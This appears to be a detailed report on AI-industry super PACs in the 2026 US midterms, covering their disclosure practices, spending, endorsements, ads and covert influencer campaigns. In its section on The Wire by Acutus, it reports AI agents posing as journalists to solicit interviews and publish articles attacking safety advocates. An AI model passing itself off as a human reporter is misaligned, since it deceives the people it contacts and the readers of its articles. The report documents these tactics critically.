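A more recent case makes the complaint look less likely to succeed. Campaign Legal Center (2022) had accused Donald Trump's committees of passing hundreds of millions of dollars through two firms, one of which campaign officials had apparently created and controlled. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss that complaint. One of their reasons was that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the first firm merely passes on money meant for someone else. Campaign Legal Center sued over the dismissal, and the case was still in court in May 2026.

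Trump's lawyers have also argued that committees rarely have to list a contractor's "ultimate payees," according to AP's *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*. This is probably the AI super PACs' best legal defense. If Lantern and Summit Ridge chose and supervised their own subcontractors, they would look more like ordinary agencies with very few clients. If the super PACs chose the subcontractors and the companies only forwarded the money, even this narrow reading of the disclosure rules would not protect the super PACs.

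Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons for hiding a pollster or an advertising agency. The vendors may have wanted to avoid being associated with a controversial industry. Political consultants also usually serve one party, and politicians may object if those consultants work for an operation that helps both. Both explanations are plausible guesses.

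A firm that works for both a candidate and a super PAC could carry plans from one to the other, which is one way to break the ban on coordination. Reporters and rival campaigns normally check for this by comparing the two sets of vendors, but they cannot do so here because Lantern and Summit Ridge are the only names given. The missing names do not prove that any coordination took place.

Think Big and American Mission made $35 million in independent expenditures over the cycle. Through April, all of their election spending had gone through the two companies, and American Mission was still paying Summit Ridge in late July. If both super PACs kept to this practice, the companies handled well over $30 million, compared with the $10.65 million in the complaint.

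The FEC has not decided the complaint because it still has no quorum. Once it has one, it will also face a backlog of investigative cases, which NOTUS reported was already in the hundreds in an article on a similar complaint. Any ruling will come after the elections in which voters might have used the information.

### Counting the money once

The same dollar can appear in the filings as a donation to Leading the Future, a transfer to Think Big, a payment to Lantern and an expenditure against Bores. Adding the lead committee's $52 million in payments to the $35 million its two main arms spent on elections would give $87 million, but $40 million of that moved within the network. Duong (2026), who tracked cryptocurrency and AI committees through July, avoided this double counting by listing money raised, transfers received and election spending in separate columns, of which only the last measures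 what the network spent on races.

Some donation totals contain a similar mistake. The donor list in Campaign Legal Center's complaint adds up to about $125 million because it counts the a16z payments twice, once for the firm and once for its founders. Koltai also gives $125 million and attributes it to FEC filings, but the filings show about $75 million from these donors. The error is hard to spot because the incorrect total happens to match the one the network announced in January.

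Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI developers and prominent individuals at more than $180 million. That total covers donations to groups on both sides of the dispute, and much of the money never went toward campaign advertisements.

The earliest widely reported spending figure, and the hardest to interpret, comes from *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026), which reported in early May that the network had spent over $13 million on primary races. Federal independent expenditures through April came to only $9.1 million, and the two arms' overhead brings the total to $11.1 million. The remaining $2 million or so could be American Mission Florida's spending on the race for governor, which also had a primary but does not appear in FEC data. If so, the $13 million figure covers more kinds of spending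 than the later totals do, and comparing them understates how quickly the network's federal spending grew.

The later totals cover only federal independent expenditures. Citation Needed's *Networks* showed $24.7 million in July, so the network had spent more than $15 million in under three months. By October 26 it had spent $34.8 million, with $27.4 million going to primaries and $7.4 million to general elections. The final total was $37.6 million, in 243 expenditures across 50 races. If the last $2.8 million went to the general election, primaries account for nearly three-quarters of the total.

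| Purpose | July 2026 | End of cycle | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Total (rounded) | $24.7 million | $37.6 million | 100% |

The network spent $18.8 million on candidates of each party, which is consistent with the equal transfers to its two arms. All the spending on Republicans supported them, while 44 percent of the spending on Democrats went to attacks, all of them against Bores. As of July, more than 60 percent of the network's spending had been on Democrats, but almost three-quarters of what it spent after that supported Republicans.

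These totals still leave out some of the cost of campaigning. About a quarter of Think Big's spending through April, $1.7 million, was for overhead rather than independent expenditures. That included $600,000 for text messages on a single day in February, presumably counted as overhead because the messages did not openly ask for a vote. The totals also omit spending by the Florida committee and the nonprofit, Build American AI. The super PACs raised about $76 million from donors, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end, so they spent at most about $55 million for all purposes. That limit includes what they gave to the Florida committee and the nonprofit, but not what the nonprofit raised from its own donors.

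## How candidates are chosen for endorsement or opposition

Leading the Future says it backs candidates of either party who support a single national framework for AI. That standard doesn't explain much, since most politicians with a view on AI could meet it. Two of the Democrats the network endorsed in spring 2026 had publicly fought preemption months earlier. Its choices are easier to understand in light of how much say each candidate had, or might soon have, over AI law, and how much the network spent supporting them.

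### The stated test

Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, described its goal as a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Fortune reported at the launch that the network would also oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects a national framework in principle. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that if Washington could agree on a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." Read literally, Leading the Future's test would allow it to endorse him. The test doesn't specify how demanding the federal law must be, which is the main point of dispute. As of May 2026, Leading the Future had not endorsed any particular bill, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman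 distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, supported the White House's March 2026 framework, which calls for overriding state AI laws.

Vlasto also denied that the network opposes state laws as such. He pointed out that it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, for which Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated weaker reporting rules and smaller penalties. But the network spent millions against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stricter version. This suggests that the strictness of the rules a candidate wants matters at least as much to the network as which government writes them.

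The network's choices in state races support the same reading. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026) reported the network's first endorsements for state legislatures on April 23, all for Republicans. They included the speaker of Florida's House, Daniel Perez, and two Georgia state senators, John Albers and Shawn Still. State legislators can pass or block state AI laws, though they can't pass a national framework.

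Both networks question candidates before choosing. Public First Action's questionnaire covers transparency, children's safety, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the division of power between Washington and the states, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Build American AI also has a questionnaire. Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon filled it in before Leading the Future endorsed her, her spokesman told Transformer. Leading the Future declined to tell Transformer why it had picked Hoyle.

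### Endorsements, pledges and expenditures

News reports often say that the network "backed" a candidate, which can mean an endorsement, a pledge, or an expenditure. An endorsement is a public statement of support and costs nothing. A pledge is an announcement of planned spending, which the network may later change. An expenditure is money committed to a race.

The amount reported for a candidate can differ a good deal from the amount later traced. In February 2026, Axios reported that the network was putting $5 million toward Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. By mid-April, the Tech Oversight Project had found a $3 million transfer within the network to American Mission Florida, which still had to spend the money.

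Counts of the network's candidates are also hard to compare. In June the advocacy group Demand Progress launched a tracker showing 21 races with spending and 13 endorsed candidates, according to Common Dreams. The endorsement count was too low, because the network had already endorsed at least 20 members of Congress, twelve Republicans and eight Democrats, not counting anyone running for a new seat. In early July CNBC counted 28 candidates the network had backed.

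### Republicans

On April 6, 2026, the network pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia's First District, Aaron Flint in Montana's First and Chris McGowan in Iowa's Fourth. Republicans already held all three districts, according to *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026). All three seats were open, like those Chris Gober and Tom Sell sought in Texas.

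Fox News reported that Donald Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan but had not yet chosen a candidate in Georgia. Siding with Trump's choice in a Republican primary helps the network because his endorsement is a strong sign of who will win and makes it harder for opponents to portray the AI industry's candidate as an outsider. But the network would sometimes back a candidate before Trump had chosen one, as it did with Kingston.

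Leading the Future also backed two Republican House candidates before the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's House campaign arm, added them to its list of candidates eligible for extra help. Roll Call's *NRCC names 9 candidates to rebranded MAGA Majority program* (2026) includes Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina in the first group, and its *NRCC adds 8 more candidates to MAGA Majority program* (2026) reports that Flint was added in late April. Leading the Future was supporting Buckhout by mid-February and Flint by early April, so it evidently wasn't working from the party's list. Buckhout is an exception to its preference for safe seats, because she was challenging a sitting Democrat, Don Davis.

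On April 16 the network named twelve House Republicans with committee or leadership posts as its "House GOP Champions", and it expanded the list in May. A member with the right post can help write or block a bill immediately, whereas Flint and Gober could not vote in the House before January 2027.

Being named a champion did not bring spending on the scale of the network's biggest races. Citation Needed lists the eight candidates on whom the network spent the most, for or against, and none is a House Republican running for re-election. The smallest of the eight sums is $985,500, so the network cannot have spent more than that on any champion defending a House seat. It spent about $17.3 million on the other 42 candidates, an average of roughly $410,000 each. An incumbent without a serious opponent may have received only the endorsement.

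### Democrats

In early April the network endorsed a group of House Democrats that included Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Most of them had a direct role in AI policy. Clarke sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation, and Subramanyam sits on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Gottheimer co-chairs the commission that House Democrats set up to develop the party's position on AI. Gomez, who sits on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, has a less direct role.

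Liccardo represents much of Silicon Valley and led the technology working group of the New Democrat Coalition, an organization of moderate House Democrats. Axios (2025) reported that he had brought first-term members of both parties together with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to discuss a preemptive federal standard, among other subjects. That was in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched.

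Clarke is harder to explain as an ally. In December 2025 she led 43 colleagues in urging Congress to keep preemption, which the network supported, out of the annual defense bill. She argued that state laws were Americans' only protection "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner" (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2025). That position allows for a national law, so she could honestly pass the network's test, but she had just organized against what its donors wanted. The endorsement looks more like an attempt to win over someone whose support a future bill might need than a reward for past votes.

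The network endorsed three more Democrats in May: Hoyle, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Menendez is on the Energy and Commerce Committee with Clarke. Torres had introduced a bill on "unleashing AI innovation" that critics considered too friendly to the industry. He faced a progressive challenger, Michael Blake, and the network eventually spent $1.1 million supporting Torres.

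Hoyle had called the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill a "Big Tech backroom deal." When Transformer asked about the endorsement, she first replied that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people," and her spokesman said she had not sought Leading the Future's support. After Transformer contacted the network for comment, her office sent a series of revised statements. She now wanted a "broad federal framework based on common sense" and said Democrats could not ignore the industry.

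Her spokesman also said that, as far as the office knew, the network had spent nothing on her. Think Big had disclosed $292,419 in advertising for her, most of it on the day the endorsement became public. He had apparently looked only for spending by Leading the Future itself, not by the other committees in its network.

Hoyle's change of tone is the clearest example of an endorsement affecting what a politician said, but it's weak evidence that her policy positions changed. She never said she would vote to override state laws, and she kept asking for protections for workers and consumers.

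The network endorsed more Democrats in September. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that industry super PACs had by then given outsized support to members of the House Democrats' AI commission. Public First had also spent about $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another co-chair of the commission.

### The call to disavow

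On April 15, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups wrote to Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam, asking them to reject the endorsement. The signers included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several children's online safety groups. They argued that preemption would remove protections for children and consumers and concentrate power over AI in Trump's hands. They also stressed that the network was funded by some of Trump's largest backers, an effective point to make to Democrats before a primary.

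By mid-May, none of the five had publicly distanced themselves from the network. Transformer wrote at the time that Hoyle would have been the first endorsed candidate to do so. Liccardo did not answer when San José Spotlight asked whether he would reject the endorsement. His office said he expected no money from the network and would accept preemption only if a federal law first provided for transparency, child safety and management of the risks from AI agents. That position is stricter than the network's own test. Liccardo was exploring a bipartisan body that would set safety standards and exempt companies that met them from stricter state laws.

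Sam Liccardo's staff learned from a reporter that the network was going to endorse him, according to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*. An aide then texted the network that the campaign would accept the endorsement but did not want financial support. Liccardo said this meant nobody could claim that "Sam's doing their bidding." A candidate can't legally stop a super PAC from spending independently, so he was relying on the network to respect his wishes. In June he said the network was not spending in his race. He needed little help, since he had just won his primary easily in one of the country's most Democratic districts.

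Accepting or refusing Leading the Future's support would have been a bigger decision for a Democrat in a close race. By October, the Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC that some OpenAI employees supported, was campaigning against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

### The White House's objection

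The network launched without consulting the White House, which objected to its plan to help Democrats as well as Republicans. In October 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that it was "a slap in the face" for companies to fund an operation run by Vlasto, a former aide to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* argued soon afterward that the warning seemed to be working, because the network's first two television advertisements praised a Republican, Gober, and attacked a Democrat, Bores.

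By February 2026, Leading the Future's network was supporting two Democrats in Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, and in April it began endorsing Democratic incumbents. Andreessen and Horowitz gave their second $25 million in the meantime, so the White House's displeasure did not deter the largest donors.

The White House and Leading the Future quarreled over control of Congress, but they largely agreed on AI policy. According to Popular Information, a leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws drew on a memo that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. In the same month as the White House's complaint, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that Build American AI's position on federal regulation also mirrored the president's. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, later told The Daily Signal that it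 wanted Congress to adopt a national framework "in partnership with the administration."

Trump's allies then announced an alternative, the Innovation Council. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it with a promised $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Axios reported that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A Democrat like Clarke would presumably have scored badly. But nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any election spending by the group, whose YouTube video promoting American AI had 15 views.

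Leading the Future remained the AI industry's main super PAC in the primaries. Its support for Democrats hurt Republicans less than the White House had feared, because much of it went to primaries in safe Democratic seats like those of Torres and Hoyle. The campaign against Bores was also in a safe Democratic seat, so it didn't help Republicans.

### Allies, incumbents or likely winners

The simplest explanation of the network's choices is that it wanted to elect allies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the donors as hoping to "stack Congress" with supporters of lighter regulation. The open seats fit this explanation well, because a new member in a safe district may serve for decades, and most of the largest sums fit it too. The network spent about $4.8 million on four candidates on Citation Needed's list who were seeking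 seats they did not hold: Bean, Jackson, Ben McAdams of Utah and Julia Letlow of Louisiana. It spent $2.1 million on the two House incumbents on the list, Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York.

But this can't explain why the network endorsed Liccardo, who needed no help, or Clarke, who had opposed preemption. A second explanation is that the network was rewarding incumbents and seeking access to them. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which works to reduce the influence of money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes a law. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, ordinary party committees have plenty of money but mostly want their own side to win and don't push candidates toward particular policies. A network concerned with one issue, by contrast, has a reason to befriend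 influential members of both parties, including some who disagree with it.

The network may also have chosen likely winners to improve its record. American Mission entered Sell's race only after he had a large lead, and Hoyle was the strong favorite in hers. A good record is useful to a group that follows the Fairshake model. The network advertised its early victories when it announced the April pledges, and by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries. Still, a group that cared mainly about its record would probably not have risked $1.4 million on Jackson, who lost a comeback attempt after nearly 14 years out of Congress.

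The network probably had all three motives, but different ones for its endorsements than for its large expenditures. Endorsing a safe incumbent was a cheap way to gain goodwill and another win. When it spent more than $1 million on a race, it was usually trying to affect a result that was still in doubt.

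## What the advertisements and online campaigns say

Leading the Future chose candidates largely for their influence over AI law, but its super PACs mostly ran ads about other subjects, such as loyalty to Trump, local jobs and immigration. Public First's super PACs often did the same. Leading the Future promoted AI more openly through its nonprofit, Build American AI, which also paid for online messages that many people would not have recognized as advertising.

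### How often the election ads mention AI

In the broadest review, Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. She concluded that the AI super PACs' ads "often do not mention AI at all." NBC News had found in February that the ads rarely mentioned AI, according to a summary by Political Bytes (2026).

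"Often" and "rarely" don't specify an exact share, which would depend on whether one counted ads, showings or dollars. Online ads are also hard to collect. The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), a library of ads from ten groups, is incomplete because the project cannot catalog every digital ad.

The network tailored its ads closely to each audience. Think Big said Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement, while American Mission, funded by the same donors, called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior." Think Big praised Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs." A report carried by ArcaMax described that wording as so generic that AI might almost have written it.

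The network sometimes argued about AI. In an early ad against Alex Bores, Think Big warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). By late February it was also attacking him over work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as NBC News reported. The network turned to immigration even in this race, where AI policy was an obvious subject because Bores had sponsored one of the country's best-known AI laws.

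Public First's super PACs also varied their message by party. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that the network's ads sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience, and the ads she cited from these two races did not mention AI.

The nonprofit Public First Action was more direct in its first ad, which ran in Tennessee in February. Axios reported that the ad supported two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws. Supporting it was surprising for a group that defends state authority, although Brad Carson had said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

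### What voters thought of AI

By mid-2026 AI was unpopular enough that the industry had good reason to avoid the subject. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams in June, cited an NBC News poll in which 56 percent of respondents viewed AI as a business negatively and 38 percent approved of it. He also cited a poll by Heatmap News, an energy and climate publication, in which Americans opposed data centers by 71 percent to 21. That margin had moved 49 points in a year, which implies that opinion had previously been almost evenly divided.

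A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 77 percent of Americans worried about data centers raising electricity costs, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. An ad that openly promoted the AI industry would therefore have been risky in either party's primary.

These questions did not cover who should regulate AI. Someone who dislikes data centers might still prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or want both levels of government to act. The results help explain why the network kept AI out of its ads, but they don't show that preemption itself would have lost votes.

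Both networks probably avoided AI because they judged that primary voters cared more about other things, at least early in the year. AI's unpopularity cannot explain Public First's choice, since its call for stronger safeguards should appeal to voters who distrust the industry. Calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior" was ordinary by the standards of other campaign ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, found many Republican candidates promoting Trump's endorsement and accusing their primary opponents of insufficient loyalty to him. Even in races for governor, about a third of ad airings mentioned him.

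### What the disclaimer reveals

Federal law requires a super PAC to state in its ads who paid for them, give an address, telephone number or website, and say that no candidate authorized them. An ad by Think Big must therefore name Think Big, but it does not have to mention Leading the Future, Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans or AI.

Viewers can search the FEC's records for the name in the disclaimer, but few are likely to do this for a 30-second ad. Even Hoyle's spokesman apparently did not notice Think Big's spending on her.

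Cooper argued that "any messaging the PAC produces will almost certainly be dishonest," because the industry's real cause is so unpopular. The ICE ads against Bores are the best evidence for his view. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors, and Bores says he left Palantir because he objected to its work for ICE. It is unlikely that the donors opposed Bores for being too close to immigration enforcement.

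The usual reply is that campaigns choose subjects that sway voters. Political Bytes notes that groups with other political aims also campaign on whatever issues matter most to voters. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told NBC News that the debate over AI was still in its infancy and would develop over future elections. If most voters had not yet made AI a priority, an ad about preemption might have wasted money.

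This is a fair defense of the choice of subject. A teachers' union may run ads about health care, and few people would call that deceptive. But a voter who sees the union's name knows roughly what it wants from a politician, whereas "Think Big" and "American Mission" could be the names of almost any group. The objection is therefore stronger against the names than the subjects. If disclaimers had to list the largest donors, the super PACs could still advertise about immigration or drug companies, and voters could take the source into account.

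Opponents can supply some of this information. Jobs and Democracy told New Yorkers that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat Bores wanted. In North Carolina's First District, an ad attacked Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). But this works only where someone can afford to run such ads, so voters in a quiet primary for a safe seat may see only the disclaimer.

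### Build American AI's campaigns

Build American AI launched in October 2025 with plans for a multimillion-dollar campaign. Axios reported that its purpose was to run issue ads promoting the industry's legislative agenda, including federal rather than state regulation. The network therefore argued for its policies mainly through the group whose donors are secret, while the super PACs, which must name their donors, focused on other subjects.

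The group also paid social media creators. In May 2026, WIRED reported on a campaign to present Chinese AI as a threat. Its reporter, Taylor Lorenz, learned of the campaign when a company called SM4 invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed the details. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) republished parts of her report, including a sample message that Build American AI had provided. In it, the creator was to begin "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", warn that China might obtain her children's personal data and take American jobs, and end "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

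The China theme matched the network's public position. WYSU reported that Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." The wording was more misleading than the argument, because "I just learned" makes a paid script sound like the speaker's own discovery. WIRED noted that many influencers do not consistently disclose who pays them. Federal election rules also generally don't require a nonprofit to include a disclaimer in a message that names no candidate and doesn't ask for votes or money.

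A later investigation found a larger network of apparently paid posts, but only a small part of it can be tied to Build American AI. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles about AI. He traced the posts through their links, which sent readers to the articles through a tracking address containing codes for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and other actions.

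He found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that appeared to come from Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI, but most of the others had no such label. Urban Legend declined to comment. Build American AI is an unlikely client for several of the campaigns. Some attacked OpenAI as "woke," although OpenAI's president was one of the network's main donors, and others defended sales of advanced chips to China. Urban Legend works for many clients, so the disclosed post suggests that Build American AI was one of them, but linking it to the other campaigns would require more evidence.

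Two false X accounts reported in June appeared to take opposite sides in the AI debate. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. One used the name Jonathan Doomer, after a mocking term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. It presented itself as a real critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence to stop the technology. Politico later described the account as a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future thought its opponents were making.

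Build American AI responded that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which plays down their importance but doesn't dispute the connection. A fake critic hides who is paying for an opinion, as an undisclosed endorsement does, but it also misleads readers about what the other side believes. In this case, it associated people who wanted safety rules with political violence.

Johnston also documented automated accounts with sexualized profiles boosting social media posts affiliated with groups the network backed. This is much weaker evidence of misconduct by the network, because anyone can direct automated accounts at someone else's post.

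### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Model Republic reported on a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which advertised "expert-sourced journalism." AI agents posing as journalists had asked people for interviews. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, only three of the site's 94 articles appeared to have human authors. The site's publicly accessible records referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent." Its articles closely followed Leading the Future's arguments against regulation and criticized researchers and advocates who worried about AI.

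The evidence that the site was automated is strong, because much of it comes from the site's own records. There is also good evidence of an indirect link to the network. Obsolete reports that Johnston found Build American AI paying a contractor that used the AI journalists. Leading the Future said it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship.

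There is no proof that anyone at the network ordered the articles or knew about them. The similarity of the arguments suggests that someone did, but a contractor trying to please a client would also have produced articles the client liked. The claim that OpenAI owned the site is weaker still. PauseAI wrote that the trail "appears to lead back to OpenAI," but a shared contractor would not establish ownership or control. PauseAI also has an interest in the dispute, since it campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and the site had attacked people with similar concerns.

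### After the June primaries

AI became a bigger election issue as the campaign went on. An NPR analysis carried by MPR News found a handful of ads mentioning data centers in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. Candidates and outside groups spent more than $45 million on such ads over those eight months, split almost equally between the parties. Most of the ads said that data centers received too many tax breaks or raised electricity bills.

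The AI super PACs may have contributed to this. After the June 23 primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's political groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Still, electricity bills would probably have become an issue without them. About $32 million of the spending on data center ads went to races for governor, where the network was far less active than in races for Congress.

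Build American AI changed its message at the end of August. It announced a campaign about data centers that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group still wanted the country to build more, but now said that new data centers "must benefit communities first." It praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for making companies pay for what they consumed, even though he had recently harshly criticized data centers and paused new grid connections pending an audit.

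This was a considerable concession to the industry's critics. Before the Texas primary in March, Ben Bius complained that preemption would override the state's rules on this point. By August, the network's nonprofit was recommending Texas as a model. Byron Donalds, whom the network supported for governor of Florida, went further and promised in an ad from his own political committee to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates."

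Build American AI had about $50 million in cash when it announced the campaign, more than Leading the Future had at mid-year. The network's announcements imply that its nonprofit and state groups had raised about $39 million by April. If so, Build American AI must have received at least $11 million more over the next few months.

Democrats increasingly made the technology industry an issue. The Tech Oversight Project counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The 2026 count overstates the attention to AI because it includes ads about Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and corporate tax breaks. The group also wanted Democrats to campaign on the subject, but it reasonably argued that campaigns test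 their messages before paying to broadcast them, so this many were unlikely to choose the same theme unless their research favored it.

The network's candidate ads seem to have changed less than its issue advertising. Koltai's review, which included ads from as late as October, found that many avoided the subject of AI. The clearest change was Building the Future, the super PAC for candidates who favored data centers, but it accounted for less than 7 percent of the network's spending on federal races.

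## The first Republican primaries, in Texas and North Carolina

In February 2026 Leading the Future spent half a million dollars on advertising for Laurie Buckhout, one of five Republicans running in North Carolina's First Congressional District. American Mission, part of the same network, had been advertising for Chris Gober in Texas since December, so Fox News (2026) wasn't quite right to call the Buckhout advertising the network's first major campaign spending. The network's two leaders used the Buckhout purchase to announce much more spending in both state and federal races.

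Buckhout, a retired Army colonel, had been the party's 2024 nominee in the district and then acting assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. She lent her campaign $2 million, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. The campaign spent about $1.3 million through the end of March, compared with $309,000 for her closest rival, Asa Buck, the sheriff of Carteret County. The network's half million dollars was more than Buck's entire campaign spent.

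She won on March 3 with 39.5 percent of the vote to Buck's 34.5, a margin of 3,397 votes. That result would have led to a runoff in Texas, but North Carolina requires only 30 percent to avoid one.

The advertising doesn't seem to have shifted many votes between the two leading candidates. Emerson College Polling's *Economy, immigration top issues among Republican primary voters* had Buckhout ahead of Buck by 26 percent to 22 around the time the network announced its purchase, with 36 percent undecided. Both candidates finished about 13 points higher, so her lead grew by only about a point, well within the poll's margin of error. She might have lost ground without the ads. In November, she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

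### Why Texas had so many open seats

Texas voted on the same day and had many more opportunities for a new super PAC. Several House Republicans were leaving, including Michael McCaul in the Tenth District, Morgan Luttrell in the Eighth and Jodey Arrington in the Nineteenth. In August 2025 the legislature had redrawn the state's congressional map to help Republicans win five seats that Democrats held. A federal court blocked the map in November, but the Supreme Court allowed the state to use it on December 4, three months before the primary.

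The new district lines left many voters with unfamiliar candidates. The Tenth District kept 55 percent of its previous population, according to Democracy Docket's *GOP lawyer who headed Texas redistricting wins congressional primary*. The fields were also crowded, with ten Republicans on the ballot in the Tenth, nine in the Ninth and six in the Eighth.

Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that voters in congressional primaries tend to know less about the candidates, which made Trump's endorsement "worth its weight in gold." For the same reason, advertising probably has more effect in these races than in races between well-known politicians.

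American Mission spent just under $2 million on four Republicans in the Texas primaries and runoffs. All four won their nominations and then their seats. The network supported no Democrats in Texas. It spent money on only one other Texas race, using $202,539 to support Nathaniel Moran in the general election. Moran, an incumbent, had faced no primary opponent and won in November by 38 points.

### Chris Gober in the Tenth District

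Gober received the most, $747,550. The Tenth District runs from Austin through College Station, the home of Texas A&M University, to rural East Texas. Trump would have won about 60 percent of its vote in 2024.

Gober, a lawyer from Austin, had been director and chief lawyer of Elon Musk's America PAC in 2024 and had represented Senator Ted Cruz in a campaign finance case before the Supreme Court. He had also worked on the new congressional map. Democracy Docket reported that he gave the Republican mapmaker instructions and "requests," which the mapmaker later refused to discuss in testimony, citing attorney-client privilege.

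In December, Trump, Cruz, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Governor Greg Abbott endorsed him. By February he had raised more than $1 million, over four times as much as anyone else in the race.

In its ad, American Mission called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight." It mentioned technology only in connection with China, saying that he would support investment in Texas to "defeat China." Gober said a little more about technology to CNN, which he told that he wanted to "champion" his district's "world-class innovators" and support policies that would help the country win "the global technology race" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). At a candidate forum in Livingston on February 1, he promised to secure the border and to fight fraud and reckless spending.

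Voters learned nothing from this about his views on state AI laws. Jon Taylor, a political scientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, still expected him to be "heavily involved in pushing for AI tech" if he won.

American Mission spent about $372,000 airing the ad and accounted for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary, The Texas Tribune reported, citing the media tracking firm AdImpact. AdImpact counts television, radio and digital advertising, so the other half of American Mission's $747,550 presumably went toward costs such as production and mail. Transformer lists no other AI super PAC in the race.

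Gober's opponents brought up his wealthy connections, though not always those in the AI industry. Robert Brown, another candidate, called him the "$300 million man" and criticized his testimony about Musk's $1 million giveaways to swing-state voters in 2024. Gober had testified that America PAC chose the recipients in advance, although Musk had said they were chosen at random.

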